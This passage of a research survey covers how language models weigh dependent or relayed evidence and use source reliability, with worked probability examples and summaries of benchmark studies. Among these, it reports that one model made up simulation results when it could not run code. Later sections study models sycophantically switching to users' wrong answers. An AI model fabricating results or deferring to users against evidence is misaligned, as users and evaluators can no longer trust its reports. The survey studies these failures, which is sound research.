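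Haiku also followed the instruction closely, with an effect that depended on δ. Its answers got worse when the reports were independent or weakly dependent, and better when they were strongly dependent. Luna rarely followed the rule. At δ = 0, it gave the rule's answer in only one of the 415 problems where that answer differed from the prior. Its mismatch still fell, because the instruction moved some of its answers off the prior and towards the target. Opus and Sol followed the instruction most closely and were harmed most by it, so a developer who checked only compliance would have wrongly ranked it as most successful on those two models.

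A gentler note told the models that copies add nothing, that new reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It did almost no harm to the closed models but helped less where help was most needed. At δ = 1, it reduced Haiku's mismatch by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the count-once instruction. Listing the reports under their sources made little difference to the four closed models on average, but it nearly doubled Gemma's mismatch at δ = 1.

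### Replacing the dependence with a word

In a follow-up on the 998 problems, Shao and colleagues kept the prior and the 65% reliability but withheld a, e and δ. The prompt instead described the correlation as low, moderate, high or very high. Opus and Sol had both matched the exact target in all 998 problems when given the numbers, but without them Opus matched it in 319 and Sol in 435.

The target in this comparison is still the posterior calculated from the withheld numbers. "Low" stood for no correlation and "very high" for complete dependence, so a model that took the words in their ordinary sense would miss the target even if it reasoned well. A match also doesn't prove that the model worked out the dependence, because in the 276 problems where the reports cancelled out, the answer is the prior whatever δ is. These problems may account for most of Opus's matches.

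Some patterns still have an exact target. Two sources that each split two to one in favour of "yes" count as exactly two independent reports at any δ below 1, so a 50% prior should rise to 78%. Other patterns limit the answer to a range. In the sample problem, the answer must lie between 78% and 92%, so a model that answered 95% would be wrong even if it was not given δ.

The wording also implies that agreement within a source should count for less when the dependence is "high" than when it is "moderate". Opus gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 for "moderate" and 1.36 for "high", and Sol gave them 1.71 and 1.23. Both adjusted in the right direction and by about the amount the hidden numbers implied. Haiku's weights, 2.28 and 2.20, did not clearly differ.

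For real questions, where nobody knows δ, Shao and colleagues recommend using items with known answers to compare Brier scores with and without an instruction. The expected difference equals the change in mismatch, but measuring it takes more items than a comparison with exact targets.

### Relayed reports

Huang and colleagues study the simplest kind of dependence, in which someone passes on a report without observing anything. In a sample prompt, the question is whether a valve is open, and the prior is 65%. Ava, who has made 8 correct and 2 incorrect measurements, checks the valve and reports "open". Cleo reads Ava's report, makes no measurement and also reports "open".

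If every level of reliability was equally likely before the track record, Ava's report has a likelihood ratio of 9/3 = 3 and raises the probability to 85%. Cleo's report does not change it. A new measurement by Ben, who has been right five times and wrong once, would raise it to 94%. A second measurement by Ava would instead raise it to 93%, slightly less because both of her reports depend on the same uncertain reliability.

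The 85% relies on an assumption about reliability that the sample prompt doesn't state. Starting from the more trusting Beta(8,2) distribution would give 88%. Under either assumption, Cleo's relayed report should not change the answer, so the prompt determines the relay's effect exactly, even for readers who dispute the posterior.

Their training method uses this. Each problem comes in several versions, such as one with Ava's report alone, one with relays added, one with a new measurement and one with both. Ordinary training teaches the model the calculated probability for seven versions. The new method keeps those targets and also penalizes the model if its answer changes after a relay, if a new measurement changes its answer by the wrong amount, or if its answer depends on the order of two measurements.

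Huang and colleagues trained two small open models both ways, three times each, on 4,000 problems. They measured belief as the log-odds between "YES" and "NO" as the next word. Both kinds of training taught the models to make those odds match the posterior; without that training, the measure would be doubtful. The table gives the errors, in log-odds, after ordinary training and after training with the extra penalties.

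| | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the change after a new measurement | 0.68 → 0.40 | 0.75 → 0.41 |
| Drift after eight relays | 1.01 → 0.09 | 1.11 → 0.12 |

The update error fell by 41% and 44%, and the drift by 91% and 89%. Each of the eight relays quoted the model's own previous answer, so the test resembles a conversation in which people repeat a model's opinion back to it. An upward drift of 1.01 would take a belief from 85% to 94%, about as far as Ben's real measurement would, while a drift of 0.09 would take it to 86%.

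A model could reduce drift by ignoring everything it reads. To rule this out, Huang and colleagues compared two reports with the same author and the same result, one that relayed an earlier measurement and one that reported a new measurement. After ordinary training, the difference between the models' responses to the two reports was 3% and 7% of the correct size. With the extra penalties it was 78% and 77%, and the responses to new measurements stayed about as accurate as before.

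The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because none of the seven versions used in ordinary training contains a relay, whereas training for the models with the extra penalties included many. Some of the improvement may come from the relay examples alone. A fairer baseline would train on the calculated probability for every version, including those with relays.

The improvement also carried over poorly to new numbers. The models had learned to discount relays better than they had learned to calculate with a source's reliability. On problems with unfamiliar priors and track records, the update error fell only from 0.98 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 1.04 to 0.90 for Phi, and both models' probabilities ended up slightly further from the target overall. The sources in training had always been right more often than wrong, but some of the new ones had records such as one correct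 and four incorrect, so a report of "open" from them should make "open" less likely.

### The limits of supplied provenance

A model may recognise that two reports share an origin and still count them twice. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 medical publications, some of which came from the same clinical trial. When asked directly which publication was independent, the model answered correctly in 10 out of 10 attempts in each of three sets. When it weighed the evidence, it gave the second report of the same trial too much credit in 5 out of 5 attempts in each set. In later sets, an instruction to group publications by study reduced this error from 4 in 5 attempts to none. The numbers are small, but the difference means that asking a model about provenance is no substitute for testing its posterior.

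Telling a model plainly where reports came from doesn't always help either. In one experiment in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), language models judged news reports that contained lies about invented people. A note stated that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story. The note did not significantly change the answers of phi4 or Llama 3.2. Gemini Flash accepted the story 79% of the time when the note came with three copies and 20% of the time when it came with ten. The two rates should have been equal, because any number of reprints provides only as much evidence as one report.

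Huang and colleagues assume that the provenance record is correct, and even a model that used provenance perfectly would depend on this. The model will count evidence twice if the record lists a relay as a new measurement, and will discard evidence if the record lists a new measurement as a relay. When links are missing, several sets of original observations may fit the same reports, each with its own posterior. Huang and colleagues don't test any of these cases in their experiments.

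Bara adds that a complete record of who read what still doesn't establish independence. Two datasets can sample the same population, and two sensors can pick up the same interference, without either appearing in the other's history. A relay can also add new information. A language model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct it from what it learned in training, which makes the paraphrase partly a second witness. Bara avoided this by using invented companies and checked that the model couldn't estimate their revenue from their names. A prompt about a real company would have to state whether the paraphraser could have known anything beyond the report.

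## Dependent witnesses when the dependence is hidden

Two witnesses say that a gate was open. Each is right 70% of the time, whether the gate is open or shut, and the prior probability that it was open is 50%. The prompt omits whether the witnesses talked to each other or looked at the same photograph. If one copied the other, the right answer is 70%. If they are conditionally independent, it is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5%. Both answers are consistent with the prompt, so the prompt has no single correct answer.

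Many other answers fit too. Let c be the probability that both witnesses are right. Each is right with probability 0.7, so the probability that only the first is right is 0.7 − c, and the same goes for the second. This leaves the probability that both are wrong:

1 − c − 2(0.7 − c) = c − 0.4

Two reports of "open" are both right if the gate was open and both wrong if it was shut, so

likelihood ratio = c / (c − 0.4)

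The value of c is at most 0.7, because each witness is right only 70% of the time, and at least 0.4, because the probability that both are wrong can't be negative. Within these limits the posterior can be anything from 70% to 100%.

| Both right (c) | Both wrong | They agree | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (one copies the other) | 30% | 100% | 2.33 | 70% |
| 59.5% | 19.5% | 79% | 3.05 | 75% |
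| 49% (independent) | 9% | 58% | 5.44 | 84.5% |
| 45% | 5% | 50% | 9 | 90% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | Infinite | 100% |

The less often the witnesses agree, the stronger their agreement is as evidence. If they agree in a share A of all cases, then

likelihood ratio = (A + 2r − 1) / (A − 2r + 1)

An experimenter can therefore determine the target by adding one sentence, such as "these two witnesses give the same answer 79% of the time, whether the gate is open or shut". Anyone can count how often the witnesses agree without knowing who was right.

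The prompt needs the words "whether the gate is open or shut" because without them, the witnesses' errors could overlap more in one case than in the other. Suppose that when the gate is shut, a reflection fools both witnesses on the same 30% of nights, but when it is open, their errors always fall on different nights. Both then say "open" on 40% of the nights when it is open and on 30% of the nights when it is shut, so the likelihood ratio is only 4/3. The first report raises belief from 50% to 70%, and the second lowers it to 57%. If the prompt allows such differences, the answer could be anywhere from 57% to 100%.

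### When dependence strengthens the evidence

Agreement between dependent sources can be stronger evidence than agreement between independent ones, although people usually think of dependence as redundancy. Suppose two cameras watch the gate from opposite sides, and glare makes each misread it on 30% of days, but never both on the same day. If the cameras agree, neither has misread the gate, so their agreement is proof. Independent cameras would sometimes be wrong together, so their agreement would be weaker evidence. The errors in this example are negatively dependent, meaning that an error by one source makes an error by the other less likely.

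Positive dependence, in which errors tend to coincide, makes agreement weaker evidence but can make other patterns of reports stronger evidence. *Dependencies in evidential reports* (Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) proves that a link between two sources can increase the support for a hypothesis when only one of them has reported or when they disagree. *Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) gives an example in which two experts, Bailey and Campbell, investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. The prior probability of sabotage is 50%. Working alone, each expert errs 20% of the time. If Bailey reads Campbell's report first, she errs 10% of the time when Campbell is right and 40% of the time when Campbell is wrong.

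| Reports | Probability of sabotage if Bailey worked alone | If Bailey read Campbell's report first |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey says "sabotage", Campbell's report is unknown | 80% | 84% |
| Bailey says "sabotage", Campbell says "no sabotage" | 50% | 60% |
| Both say "sabotage" | 94% | 90% |

Part of the advantage comes from accuracy, since Bailey is right 84% of the time when she reads the report, instead of 80%. But an independent expert who was right 84% of the time would raise the probability only to 57% when Campbell disagreed. The other three percentage points come from the dependence. Bailey seldom departs from a correct report she has read, so her disagreement is evidence that Campbell was wrong.

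Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado gave this story to 200 people and asked how often Bailey would err after reading a correct or an incorrect report. The participants then judged whether the dependent or the independent version gave more support for sabotage, or whether both gave equal support. After a single report, 34% of the judgments matched what the participant's own estimates implied, and after contradictory reports 36% did. Guessing would have produced 33%. A test that labels "dependent reports count for less" as correct would reward the same mistake in a language model.

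### Reports alone do not reveal their dependence

Bara turns the contrast between a copy and an independent report into a theorem about every possible rule for combining them. The rule receives two agreeing reports and their reliability r, with an even prior. The right answer is r if one report is a copy and r²/(r² + (1 − r)²) if they are independent. The rule receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer q. Wherever q lies, it is at least half the gap away from one of the two correct answers. The worst-case error is therefore at least

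r(1 − r)(2r − 1) / (2[r² + (1 − r)²])

For r = 0.7, this minimum is 7.2 percentage points, and only an answer of 77.2% keeps the error that low in both cases. Choosing answers at random doesn't help, because the average error then has the same minimum. With ten agreeing reports, the two correct answers are 70% and 99.98%, and the minimum rises to 15 points.

The theorem does not settle whether the wording of real reports could reveal the dependence. Bara tested one common method, which groups reports with similar text and counts each group as one source. A small language model estimated the revenue of 200 invented companies from memos. Each set of four reports came from either one memo or four. A program then replaced the model's explanations with stock text that used either similar or different vocabulary, without changing the estimates.

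The different vocabulary raised the average number of groups by 1.4. Going from one memo to four raised it by 0.04, which Bara could not distinguish from zero. No similarity threshold worked well for both kinds of reports. Bara made the wording unrelated to the number of memos, so the experiment shows that wording can mislead a similarity-based method, but not how often it does. Elsewhere, similar wording may well be good evidence of a common origin.

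Knowing that reports share an origin isn't always enough to correct for their dependence. As described earlier, when Bara treated 32 readings of one memo as independent, his 95% intervals contained the truth only 26% of the time. A second method accounted for the shared memo but assumed that the model's reading errors were independent, and its intervals contained the truth 85% to 94% of the time. Bara then estimated the correlation between the errors from 100 other companies, and including it raised the figure to between 94% and 95%. A record of who read which memo would not contain this correlation.

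A provenance record can show that one report repeats another, but even a complete record can't prove that two reports are independent, because their sources can share influences that it doesn't list. Sources may also hide links to gain influence if independent reports count for more. A line in a prompt such as "no shared sources on record" therefore doesn't determine the correct posterior, and the experimenter has to state independence as a premise.

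### Juries that share evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem requires jurors to err independently, which is unlikely if they all hear the same evidence. According to Bara, *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) assumes that the truth affects the votes only through that evidence. The majority's accuracy then need not approach 100% as the jury grows, because misleading evidence can lead even perfectly competent jurors to the wrong verdict.

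Suppose the evidence points to the truth 80% of the time, and each juror independently reads it correctly five times in six. Each juror is then right 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 70% of the time, the same as an independent juror with r = 0.7.

| Jurors | Majority right, independent jurors | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| 101 | More than 99.99% | 80% |

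If the evidence has a 20% chance of being misleading, adding jurors can correct for misreadings but can't reduce that chance. The jury's maximum accuracy depends on how the jurors' errors divide between misreadings and misleading evidence. If the jurors never misread the evidence and it is right 70% of the time, a jury of any size is right 70% of the time. A prompt that states only each juror's reliability doesn't specify how much of the error comes from each source.

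Shared evidence can even turn unanimity into evidence against the verdict. Suppose that in one case in ten someone has planted evidence that fools every juror. In the other nine, each juror is independently right seven times in nine, so each is again right 70% of the time overall. Starting from an even prior, the posterior after a unanimous "guilty" is:

| Jurors who all say "guilty" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
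|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of guilt | 70% | 79% | 79% | 72% | 42% | 6% |

Without planted evidence, ten such jurors would all be right only 8% of the time, because someone usually errs. Planted evidence makes them unanimous every time, so it becomes the better explanation for their agreement. With two or three witnesses, the posterior can't fall below 70% as long as the dependence is the same for true and false claims. That lower limit doesn't hold for ten witnesses, and a tester who sees only the reliabilities can't mark even a posterior of 42% as wrong.

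### A disputed counterexample

Unstated dependence has caused a similar problem in philosophy. The AGM theory, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, describes how someone should revise a set of outright beliefs, without probabilities. Under one proposed addition to the theory, a person who learns something and then learns something incompatible with it should end up with the beliefs they would have had if they had learned only the later thing.

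*When is an example a counterexample?* (Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn, 2013) examines a counterexample from Robert Stalnaker. Two fair coins lie in two boxes. Alice reports heads in box 1, and Bert reports heads in box 2. Carla and Dora, who are more reliable, then report tails in box 1 and tails in box 2, respectively. Elmer, the most reliable of all, then reports heads in box 1. It seems we should now believe heads in box 1 and tails in box 2, because Elmer said nothing about the coin in box 2. But his report is incompatible with "both tails", so the rule discards that whole belief, including the part that came from Dora, and restores the earlier belief in two heads.

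Pacuit and colleagues reply that the right answer depends on how the reports are related. For example, suppose the odds that a report is right are 10 to 1 if it comes from Alice or Bert, 100 to 1 if it comes from Carla or Dora, and 1,000 to 1 if it comes from Elmer.

| | Tails in box 2 before Elmer's report | After Elmer's report |
|---|---|---|
| All reports independent | 91% | 91% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between Alice's and Bert's errors, and between Carla's and Dora's | 92% | 5% |

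In the correlated case, Elmer's report makes it very likely that Carla was wrong and Alice was right. Dora has only about an even chance of being right if Carla was wrong, while Bert has a 95% chance of being right if Alice was right. Bert's report of heads now outweighs Dora's report of tails, and the rule's answer is correct. The dependent model that Pacuit and colleagues use changes the witnesses' reliabilities along with the dependence, but this example shows that the reversal can occur even when the reliabilities stay the same.

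They also describe a version in which Carla's and Dora's reports are independent but Elmer's is not. Elmer usually defers to Carla and overrules her only if he suspects her method. Dora used the same method, so Elmer's disagreement with Carla also discredits Dora's report.

Stalnaker called the witnesses independent, and if he meant conditionally independent, his answer of tails is right. Pacuit and colleagues object that he didn't specify which kind of independence he meant. Their better point is that the contents "both tails" and "heads in box 1" contradict each other, but the facts that Carla said "tails" and that Elmer said "heads" do not. If the model treats these facts as what the listener learns, the rule for incompatible information never applies. As in the Monty Hall problem, the error comes from conditioning on a report's content and ignoring how the report came about.

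### Answers when no single posterior exists

An experimenter who doesn't want to state the dependence can still score an answer in several ways. The table applies them to the two witnesses with r = 0.7 who say the gate was open.

| Method | Added assumption | Result | What a tester can mark as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior over dependence structures | A 50% chance that one witness copied, otherwise independence | 75% | Any other answer, if the prompt states the chance |
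| Interval | The dependence is the same for open and shut gates | 70% to 100% | Answers below 70% |
| Narrower interval | Also, no negative dependence | 70% to 84.5% | Answers outside the interval |
| Dempster-Shafer combination | Each source works 70% of the time, independently of the other | Support 91%, possibility 100% | Mistakes in applying the rule |

**A prior over structures** treats whether one witness copied the other as another unknown. With a 50% chance of copying, both witnesses say "open" with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.595 if the gate is open, and with probability 0.195 if it is shut. The posterior probability that the gate is open is therefore 75%. A model that averaged the answers for the two cases, 70% with copying and 84.5% without, would give 77%. That is too high because the witnesses' agreement is also evidence of copying, and raises its probability from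 50% to 63%.

The target is exact only if the prompt includes the 50%. Otherwise it reflects the experimenter's opinion. Treating all correlations as equally likely doesn't avoid this, because the experimenter still has to choose their range. The target is 75% if correlations range from 0 to 1, and 79% if the range also includes every possible negative correlation. Listing the structures also becomes impractical as the number of sources grows. Ten people form 45 pairs, and if each pair may or may not have talked, there are about 35 trillion possible networks. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, point out that people rarely know whom their sources have spoken to, so they can't draw the network they would need for the calculation.

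**An interval** lets a tester avoid choosing among the structures, but many answers then count as correct. It can also cover an unknown prior. If a claim has a prior somewhere between 20% and 60%, a "yes" from one witness with r = 0.7 gives a posterior between 37% and 78%. A tester can mark an answer of 85% as wrong but not one of 50%. Bara recommends cautious methods when the dependence is unknown, which for the two witnesses would mean answering 70%. That policy is sensible for someone who fears overconfidence, but an answer of 80% still wouldn't be an error.

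**Dempster-Shafer theory**, which Haenni and Hartmann use for their general model, allows evidence to leave a question open. The degree of support for a claim is the probability that the evidence proves it. The degree of possibility is 1 minus the probability that the evidence disproves it. Suppose a source reports the truth when it works, which is 70% of the time, and nobody knows what it reports otherwise. One "yes" gives the claim a support of 70% and a possibility of 100%. Two such sources fail together 9% of the time if they fail independently, so two "yes" reports give a support of 91%, the same figure that Hooper's rule of 1699 gives.

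Dempster-Shafer theory can represent ignorance about a source, but its usual rule for combining evidence assumes the sources are independent. If two agreeing sources each have a 70% chance of working and the second copied the first, the support for their report should stay at 70%. When the dependence is hidden, the chance that at least one source is working could be anything from 70% to 100%. Haenni and Hartmann leave dependence to future work.

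The combination rule can also remove uncertainty about the prior without justification. When it is applied to the prior of between 20% and 60%, one "yes" from a witness with r = 0.7 reduces the interval to 64%, the Bayesian answer for a prior of 43%. The problem gives no reason to prefer 43%, so a tester who used 64% as the target would wrongly penalise a model that answered 50%, the correct answer for a prior of 30%.

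Some questions need none of these methods, because their answer is the same however the witnesses depend on each other. In an example from *The problem of dependency*, Alex and Jessie each predict a storm correctly 68% of the time. If both predict one, the probability of a storm rises from 50% to 82% if they heard separate forecasts and to 76% if they heard the same one. In another case, the listener hears only from Danny, who has talked to both. Danny says "storm" 70% of the time if both predicted one, 50% if one did and 30% if neither did. If he says "storm", the posterior probability of a storm is 57% whether the forecasts were shared or separate.

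Pilditch and colleagues attribute this to using the same probabilities for Danny in both cases, but the same probabilities can give different answers. If Danny said "storm" only when both friends predicted one, the posterior would be 76% or 82%, depending on the case, as if the listener had heard the friends directly. In the original example, each friend who predicts a storm adds 20 points to the chance that Danny says "storm", so the posterior depends only on the average number of such predictions, which the friends' reliabilities determine. The same is true of the clerk who picks one witness by lot. An experimenter can use either example to set an exact target without mentioning the dependence.

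### Copied news

News articles often have a hidden common origin. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, a text-comparison program linked 19% of 200,000 English-language articles to a near-copy at another outlet. In a labelled sample of 150 linked pairs, the most common reasons were a shared news-agency story and shared ownership, and 27 pairs were false matches.

The experiment on language models used 80 lies about invented people. Each lie appeared in one report or several, with the reports attributed to invented outlets, and four models judged whether it was true or false. The table gives the share of lies each model accepted.

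| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The prompts gave no priors or error rates, so none of these percentages is right or wrong by itself. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because the reports were their only evidence. The three different wordings could have come from one source or three, so it is unclear how much acceptance should have risen. The note removes this uncertainty, because reprints of one story should count about as much as a single report. With the note, Llama and phi4 still accepted far more lies than after one report, and Gemini Pro accepted far fewer.

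True-or-false answers exaggerate such differences, because a small change in belief near 50% can reverse the answer. When the models could also answer "unsure", Gemini Pro accepted 11% of the lies after one report and none after three copies with the note. It was unsure about the rest in both cases, so its overreaction to the note looks much milder. Three copies without the note still raised phi4's acceptance from 33% to 96% and Gemini Pro's from 11% to 59%.

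When another version of the prompt attributed all three copies to one outlet, Llama accepted none of the lies and phi4 accepted 62%. Llama seems to have responded to the number of outlets, while phi4 also responded to repetition. A false note that the copies were independent made no significant difference to any model. A note that three different wordings were rewrites of one story lowered Gemini Pro's acceptance from 100% to 36% but barely affected phi4 or Gemini Flash.

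Software can remove some copies before a model processes them. The text-comparison program flagged 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model reworded. A second program checked how many names and numbers in a report were new. It flagged 91% of the rewrites by phi4 and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it flagged only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had written different articles from the same source.

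Such a program is itself a witness about dependence, with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Suppose two articles have a 50% chance of sharing a source, and the program doesn't flag them. If the only alternative to independence is a machine rewrite, the probability of a shared source falls to 8%. If the alternative is that two journalists worked from the same press release, it falls only to 46%.

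Using both programs to remove copies reduced the share of reworded lies that phi4 accepted from 67% to 14%. But neither program could detect liars who agreed on a false story and reported it separately. When two sources coordinated this way, the share of lies that phi4 accepted fell only from 62% to 61%.

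## Testimony without stated numbers

Newspapers, colleagues and websites rarely state how often they are wrong. People have to judge their reliability before weighing what they say, sometimes from only a name, a job title or a confident tone. A language model that revises its beliefs correctly when a prompt supplies the error rates may not do so as well when the prompt omits them.

### The calculator objection

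When a prompt gives the prior, the error rates and the dependence between reports, the problem is mostly arithmetic, and leading models are very good at it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol missed the exact target in at most two of 2,976 problems that gave all these details.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that such scores depend heavily on whether a model works out its answer in writing. They invented eight classes of protein and gave models the prior, the results of up to six experiments and every probability needed to interpret them. Without written reasoning, the models' final probability for the true class was more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact program's. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact posterior. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run code, but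 wrote a working program and matched the exact program's results when it could. A model that answers a passing question about a news story may do no such reasoning or calculation.

A calculator can help only after someone has chosen the right calculation. Someone has to know, for example, to leave a relayed report out of the sum, or to let an audit override a source's own claim about its accuracy, which Yang and Yeung's trained model usually got wrong.

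The best argument for stated numbers is that they separate weighing evidence from estimating reliability. If a model relies too heavily on a newspaper's report, it may have overestimated the newspaper's reliability, or it may have estimated the reliability correctly but failed to use that estimate when weighing the report. Stating the reliability rules out the first explanation.

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, shows how much the two skills depend on each other. A program had to work out the current value of a fact from conflicting statements about it. When it used Bayes' theorem but treated every statement as equally reliable, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 74% for keeping the newest statement. When it used Bayes' theorem with the true reliabilities, it was right every time.

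When a test states how reliable each witness is, a failure is more informative than a pass. Poor reliability estimates can't explain the failure, but a pass doesn't show whether the model can estimate reliability on its own.

### Popular and reliable news sites

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues tested both skills on real news sites. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's pupil-teacher ratio in a given year. They then told each model that a news site had given a certain answer, and asked again. The claimed answer was the true one multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which they measured with a composite of existing ratings.

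The size of a model's revision correlated only weakly with the site's popularity (0.07) and even more weakly with its reliability (0.03). When two sites made the same claim about the same question, models revised more for the more reliable one 51% to 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, so these figures may not describe current models, though newer and larger models in the test were no better at favouring reliable sites.

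To find the cause, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site before revising. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the sites' actual reliability. The models' revisions had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with actual reliability. The revisions seem to have tracked reliability poorly both because the ratings were only moderately accurate and because the models only partly used them.

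Ashkinaze and colleagues compare the 0.46 with a maximum of 1, but even a perfect reasoner would score below 1, because a revision also depends on how far the claim is from the model's first answer. Suppose a reasoner moves 80% of the way towards a good source's claim and 20% of the way towards a poor source's claim. If the good source's claim is 10 units away and the poor source's is 200, the reasoner moves 8 units for the good source and 40 for the poor one. Comparing sites that make the same claim, as in the 51% to 52% figure, avoids this problem.

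### Is a user's opinion evidence?

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) kept a false claim fixed and varied its source. They took multiple-choice questions that two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna), Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer. The sentence came from the user, an acquaintance of the user, an expert, a textbook, several sources that agreed, or a lookup tool.

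The models adopted a wrong answer more often when it came from a credible source than from the user, and more often from the user than from an acquaintance. When the user and a professor endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the professor more often than with the user. The models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%.

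Shapira and colleagues conclude that models treat a user's opinion as information and give it too much weight. A desire for the user's approval can't explain much of the effect. In another experiment, the user's false claim had about the same influence whether the prompt said that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. Separate checks showed that the models understood who would see it.

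Reducing that weight can also make a model ignore good advice. The next comparison included questions that the models had first answered wrongly, with someone now endorsing the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's suggestion 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. A test that counted only agreement with users would rate Opus higher, even though Opus rejected many useful corrections. Instructions to resist the user's opinion also reduced the influence of other sources.

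In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues also found a link between agreeing with users and accepting claims from reliable sources. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported agreement with users, and set them to zero. The models then agreed with users less, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same.

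These results make it harder to defend treating a user's disagreement as no evidence, as Yang and Yeung's July benchmark does for bare pressure. If users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, as in the earlier example, even a weak objection can justify switching from an answer held with only moderate confidence.

Repetition is a better candidate for zero weight. If a user states an opinion and then repeats it without checking anything, the second statement adds no evidence. A test designer could state in the prompt that this user always repeats an opinion, right or wrong. The correct answer would then be the same after three statements as after one, even if nobody knew how reliable the user was.

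Switching to a wrong answer isn't always a mistake in these tests. Suppose a model is 85% confident in its answer to a four-option question and divides the other 15% evenly. If an independent source with 90% accuracy and evenly spread errors names another option, the model should switch, even if its first answer was right. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma adopted a source's wrong answers 1.3% of the time when the source's stated accuracy was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. The paper rightly doesn't call this excessive deference, because judging that would require knowing the models' confidence. The same caution applies to *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), in which the words "according to the verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of correct trivia answers in seven of eight models. If the source had been verified,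 switching would often have been reasonable.

### When a report only looks rigorous

A report's style can affect how much a model trusts it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had six models read a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated the same quantity. They varied whether one source, an analyst, gave only a number, described a sensible method, or added valid or impossible statistics.

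In one case, the analyst claimed to know a customer retention rate to within 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, when the real margin of error would be about 1.7 points. The other two cases had a p-value too small for the study's design and a correlation too high for such noisy data.

When the analyst disagreed with all three other sources, impossible statistics added about 74% as much to the analyst's influence as valid ones did, averaged over models and cases. Yet the models could often find the same errors when asked to review the analyst's message by itself. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show why the cases need to be treated separately. The last three columns give the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the model's estimate, averaged over different patterns of agreement.

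| Case | Finds the error when asked | Method only | Valid statistics added | Impossible statistics added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Marketing | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Public health | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

Pradhan and Goley argue that an analyst who gives impossible statistics should get no more trust than one who gives none. Opus met this standard in the retention case. It didn't in the marketing case, but there it usually couldn't find the error even when asked. The public health case is the clearest failure, because Opus could find the error and still gave the analyst more influence with impossible statistics than with valid ones. A model may therefore not use an ability in an ordinary task even if it shows that ability when asked, and this applies to weighing stated reliabilities too.

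Pradhan and Goley then gave models a checklist of the exact errors to look for. They describe the result as blanket scepticism, because the checklist could also reduce trust in valid statistics. Their figures are somewhat more encouraging, since the gap between scores for valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. On their scale, 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the analyst. Without the checklist, Opus scored 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. With it, Opus scored 0.28 and 0.50. Some other models, however, scored higher with both kinds of statistics when given the checklist.

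### Confidence as a clue to reliability

Singh used a language model to estimate the reliability of statements from their wording. The estimates averaged 0.95 for statements with words such as "confirmed" and 0.23 for hedged statements. A program then used the estimates in Bayes' theorem to track facts that changed over time. The table shows how often each method identified the current fact in 60 invented scenarios.

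| Method | Confident statements are usually true | Confident statements are false, hedged ones true |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem with reliability from wording | 100% | 0% |
| A language model reads every statement | 90% | 17% |
| Keep the newest statement | 67% | 42% |
| Keep the most frequent statement | 46% | 50% |

Singh built the link between confidence and truth into the scenarios, so the 100% result shows that the method works when the link holds, but not that the link holds in real conversations. A liar can easily break it, and false statements written to sound authoritative received an average reliability of 0.96.

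Singh's remedy is to limit trust in a statement according to its channel, however confident the statement sounds. With a limit of 0.2 for web pages, even 50 false statements from the web couldn't overturn four trusted ones. But a limit of 0.3 on a channel that carried true corrections reduced accuracy from 100% to 54%.

Both results follow from the witness model. With two possible answers, a source with r = 0.2 is usually wrong, so each false statement from it makes the truth more probable. For the same reason, a true correction from a source with r = 0.3 makes the truth less probable. To simply ignore a channel, the program should use r = 0.5. A limit slightly above 0.5 is risky because the program treats repeated statements as independent. At r = 0.6, each of 50 copies adds 0.41 to the log-odds, for a total of 20, while four trusted statements with r = 0.95 add only 12. The program also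 accepted false statements that came through a trusted tool, unless it traced them to their original source.

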